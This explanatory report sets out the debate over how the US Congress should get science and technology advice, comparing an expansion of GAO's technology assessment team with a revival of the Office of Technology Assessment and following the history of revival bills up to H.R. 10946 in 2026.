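Congress closed OTA by cutting off its funding but never repealed the 1972 act that founded it, so in theory one line in a spending bill could reopen the office. *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (Graves and Schuman 2020) dates the first attempts to revive OTA to within a few years of its closure. Meanwhile, Congress gave more and more of OTA's old work to GAO. People who want Congress to have better technical advice now disagree about whether to enlarge GAO's team, revive OTA or do both.

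### The case for building up GAO

STAA already has staff, a handbook and working relations with federal agencies, so Congress could expand it without creating a new organization. The Star Tribune noted that some people see this route as politically easier, and events so far support them. In 2019 the Senate's push for STAA succeeded, while the House's attempt to restore OTA failed. GAO was also willing, and Gene Dodaro, who then led it, told a budget hearing that "we're prepared, if you decide to go that way", as the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported.

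GAO's supporters can also point to the CHIPS Act, a $280 billion package for American research and semiconductor manufacturing. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) says that STAA compiled more than 70 policy options during the debate, briefed committees privately and later published a plain-English report. This is good evidence that committees consulted STAA, but weaker evidence that its options changed the law. Tim Persons, while GAO's chief scientist, also said that his team had trained congressional staff on blockchain and built experimental tools for overseeing agencies.

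In 2018, Congress commissioned a study of its options for getting science and technology advice. The National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), a nonprofit that advises government, published the study in November 2019 and did not recommend reopening OTA. It recommended that the Congressional Research Service answer technical questions faster and that GAO adapt its procedures to technology assessment. It also proposed a new Office of the Congressional S&T Advisor, which would help committees recruit science advisers and watch for emerging issues. The adviser would lead a council to coordinate these bodies. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* suggested that the arrangement was confusing.

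Graves and Schuman objected that NAPA assumed GAO would do most of the technology assessment and did not address how to divide the money. If they are right, NAPA's study is weaker evidence against a new OTA than its conclusions suggest.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act fact sheet* (2026) describes a draft bill to create an office with almost the same name as the adviser's office NAPA proposed. It would be a nonpartisan hub for science and technology resources. In July 2026 the commission listed the bill as available for introduction in both chambers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress* instead proposes a hub inside STAA to connect members with outside experts.

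### The case for reviving OTA

Calls for a revival multiplied in the autumn of 2026, mostly because of AI. Moran (2026) argues in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that Congress has few trustworthy sources besides the industry. Six of the largest technology companies together employ about 360 lobbyists, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress. Tudor (2026), who had proposed a "Congressional Futures Office" with Justin Warner in 2019, also called for a revival in *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*.

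Kate Kohn's *I Want My OTA* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that lobbyists for AI companies were circulating draft bills. One would let the government block a model only if it foresaw an imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. Independent advisers could tell members whether such thresholds make sense. But GAO is also independent of the industry, so this example supports more in-house expertise at either GAO or a revived OTA.

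The argument for a separate office rests more on its board and mission. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* contrasts the proposed office with GAO, which it says mainly evaluates existing programmes, and with the Congressional Research Service, which has to cover every subject before Congress. The federation also expects members to trust evidence more if both parties help govern the office that produces it. Its description of GAO fits the agency as a whole but leaves out STAA's technology assessments.

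In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Kevin Kosar, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls STAA "better than nothing" but not a one-for-one replacement for OTA. In a 2018 paper for the R Street Institute, another think tank, he and Zach Graves argued for rebuilding a version of OTA.

Some of the harsher criticisms of GAO are out of date. The Washington Examiner's *Restoring Congress's Brain* said GAO's assessments were not really comparable in quality to OTA's, but it was discussing a handful of early ones. An opening statement at a December 2019 House science committee hearing described GAO as "still far from filling the gap", but STAA was then less than a year old.

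The board's power to subpoena documents might give a revived OTA an important advantage over GAO in assessing AI, because GAO mostly lacks that power with private companies. The 2023 bill to revive the office would have left the power in place. The board would be evenly split between the parties, so it would need votes from both to subpoena an AI developer, which would probably make subpoenas rare. Companies might still share more if they knew the board could compel them to.

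### Keeping both offices

Graves and Schuman would keep STAA and add a smaller office called the Technology Assessment Service. STAA would study federal research spending, purchases and programmes, where GAO's experience as an auditor helps. The new service would advise on regulating the private sector and look for emerging technologies that Congress may need to deal with.

They think GAO's insistence on verifiable facts suits audits but makes some technology questions harder to handle. Their examples are the ethics of gene editing and the effects of social media on democracy, where an assessment may need to weigh values or consult the public. When it is unclear which office should handle a request, they would have the heads of the offices decide with whoever made it.

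Generative AI would produce many such requests. GAO's audit of federal agencies' AI use clearly belongs with STAA, and its October 2024 report on developers would fit better with the new service. But agencies buy models from those developers, and a study of cybersecurity has to cover both groups. The two offices would need to work together or risk interviewing the same people twice.

### Why Congress closed OTA

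Erica Goldman's *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that OTA closed because too few members of Congress used it. Goldman draws on research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who found that advice influences decisions only when people see it as credible, legitimate and salient (relevant to the decision at hand), and that efforts to improve one of these qualities usually weaken the others. She thinks OTA achieved credibility and legitimacy but never salience.

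Moran blames OTA's closure on the conservative movement and Newt Gingrich, the Republican who became Speaker in 1995. Some evidence suggests a political grudge. OTA's reports had sharply criticised President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper on missile defence, and OTA refused. CSRL's *Technology booms as congressional scrutiny withers* (2026) quotes a speaker named Morgan as saying that this highly visible work was partly what got OTA into trouble.

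Some Republicans also thought OTA leaned left, a reputation that dated from its first years. By 1977 its founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a *New York Times* columnist had accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the agency. Donald Lambro called its studies "frequently shoddy" and "often ignored", according to Bunk, a history website. GAO's 1977 review, however, found that OTA had made significant contributions.

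Graves and Schuman accept that these grievances mattered but think symbolism mattered much more. Republicans had promised to shrink government and wanted to start with Congress. David Mason of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told a House hearing in April 1995 that OTA did "good work and useful work". He still wanted Congress to abolish it so that Republicans would have the moral authority to cut elsewhere.

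The votes crossed party lines. Republican senators Ted Stevens and Chuck Grassley defended OTA, while Harry Reid, a Democrat, called it a luxury. An attempt to move its functions to the Congressional Research Service, which is part of the Library of Congress, nearly succeeded, but the Librarian of Congress fought it off.

Goldman's explanation needs qualifying because OTA received many more requests than it could take on. Committee chairs wanted plenty of studies, but the Republican takeover had just replaced those chairs, and members who could not request studies had little reason to defend the office. Low use among ordinary members therefore better explains why OTA was easy to cut than why Republicans wanted to make cuts.

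### Independence, speed and expertise

The main worry about GAO is that audit habits will constrain its technology work. Outside evaluators praised GAO's 2002 pilot assessment but warned that an audit organisation's culture is "quite different" from what technology assessment needs. Graves and Schuman suggest giving STAA its own budget line and hiring authority. They point to the Congressional Research Service, which is part of the Library of Congress but has research independence by law. Too much separation would make it harder for STAA's staff to draw on the expertise of colleagues elsewhere in GAO.

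A board of legislators creates the opposite danger, that members will interfere in the office's work. In the 1970s some board members had their own aides working inside OTA. The board later withdrew from decisions about whom to hire and which experts to put on panels. John Gibbons, OTA's director from 1979, also tried hard to keep the office clear of disputes between the parties. Fixing the problem took most of a decade, according to Goldman. A new office should probably have those limits in its rules from the start.

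Neither GAO nor OTA has a good record on speed. GAO's April 2025 assessment took nearly as long as a typical OTA report. Transformer reports that Germany's parliament, which kept its equivalent of OTA, had a study of generative AI within six months of ChatGPT's launch. A legislature's technology office can evidently work faster than OTA did if it publishes shorter or less exhaustive studies.

Kosar doubts that such an office would attract people at the cutting edge of AI, but thinks it could hire people who know far more than the average legislator. AI companies offer pay that Congress cannot match. Britain has exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits, and Congress could do something similar for GAO or a revived OTA. Borrowing experts from companies is cheaper, but critics already complain that technology fellowships in Congress have too many links to the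 industry.

### Getting members to use the work

GAO prioritizes work that Congress mandates, then requests from congressional leaders and committees, then requests from individual members, which it rarely gets to in practice. Letting every member request work from a new office would address the weakness Goldman identifies in OTA, but could bring in more requests than a small staff can answer.

More advice will help only if someone in Congress has time to read it. House committee staff fell from 1,947 in 1994 to 1,306 in 1996. The House science committee's staff fell from 92 to 51 between 1994 and 2016, while the staff of House leaders more than doubled. Graves and Schuman warn that a new OTA could therefore be less effective than the old one even if Congress copied it exactly. The staff shortage is equally a problem for GAO's reports, and it is the best argument for NAPA's proposed adviser,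 who would help committees hire people able to use technical reports.

### Whether a separate office would be safer

In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49 per cent cut to GAO's funding, according to Duffany (2025), in *Bring back the OTA*. CSRL's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* reported that about 2,200 jobs were at risk and that GAO officials were particularly worried about technology assessment, which could end without enough money.

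GAO appears to have avoided a cut that large, since its acting head's staffing request for fiscal 2027 is only about a tenth below the 2024 level. Still, the episode shows that putting technology assessment inside a large agency does not protect it from disputes over the agency's other work.

Advocates of a revival treat the proposed cut as a reason for a separate office, but OTA's closure is evidence against one. OTA took less than 1 per cent of the budget for Congress and its support agencies, and its small size made it an easier target for cuts. Grassley told the Senate that one OTA study of a plan to buy computers for the Social Security Administration had saved $368 million, but Congress closed the office anyway.

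The same annual spending bill would fund both GAO and a new OTA, so a hostile majority could cut both at once. GAO has some protection because many committees depend on its audits, but that would not protect the technology assessments it starts itself. Keeping two offices would make Congress somewhat less vulnerable to losing either one, but it would have to fund both every year.

The amounts under discussion are small but vary widely. In 2019, House Democrats proposed $6 million to restart OTA (Cahlink, 2019, *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*). The House included the money in its spending bill, but the Senate did not agree. STAA expected to spend $15 million on staff in fiscal 2020, when it had about 70 people, so $6 million would have paid for fewer than 30. Graves now estimates that an equivalent of the old OTA would cost closer to $100 million a year. An office with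 $6 million could answer questions and write short briefings but could hardly replace STAA.

### H.R. 10946

Representative Mark Takano introduced H.R. 10946, the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act, on 29 October 2026. His co-sponsors were fellow Democrats Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster, and Republican Jay Obernolte, who had released a draft framework for regulating advanced AI models in June. In the announcement Beyer published, Casten said he felt confident evaluating energy technologies but could not claim the same expertise on cybersecurity or gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a population.

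The new office would report on nationally important trends in science and technology. It would have to answer questions within two weeks, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). It could employ scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups for up to a year. It would also coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplicating their work. The bill does not specify any funding.

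Two weeks is long enough to summarise existing research or explain a draft bill, but far too short for a full assessment. If the office is small, a steady stream of quick questions could leave little time for long studies. Because borrowed staff can stay for only one year, an expert could also leave before a typical OTA assessment was finished.

Both parties would help govern the office. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), an earlier bill from Takano, Foster, Casten and Beyer, kept the evenly split board but had the leaders of both parties appoint its members jointly. Any member of Congress could request an assessment, and the office would try to do equal numbers for each party. Staff could give briefings and help with legislation without waiting for the board to review their work.

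The 2023 bill also required the office to publish its completed findings and report each year how many requests it had received and what it had done with them. Those figures would show early on if the office was being little used, which Goldman blames for OTA's closure. To avoid duplication, the bill required the office to coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service, but it did not specify who would decide if they disagreed.

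Takano has introduced versions of this bill since 2019. LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019) lists the most supporters, 51 Democrats and one Republican in the House.

| Year | Sponsors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 51 Democrats and one Republican in the House; Thom Tillis (Republican) and Mazie Hirono (Democrat) in the Senate | The House bill died in committee |
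| 2022 | Takano and other House members | Died in committee |
| 2023 | 11 Democrats in the House; Ben Ray Luján (Democrat) and Tillis in the Senate | Neither bill advanced beyond committee |
| 2026 | Four Democrats and one Republican in the House | Newly introduced as of 2 November |

Like the data centre bills, H.R. 10946 will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. That looks unlikely, because the bill was introduced about two months before the end of the term. The incoming Democratic majority in the House may not help, since Democrats also controlled the House when the 2019 and 2022 versions failed to get out of committee.
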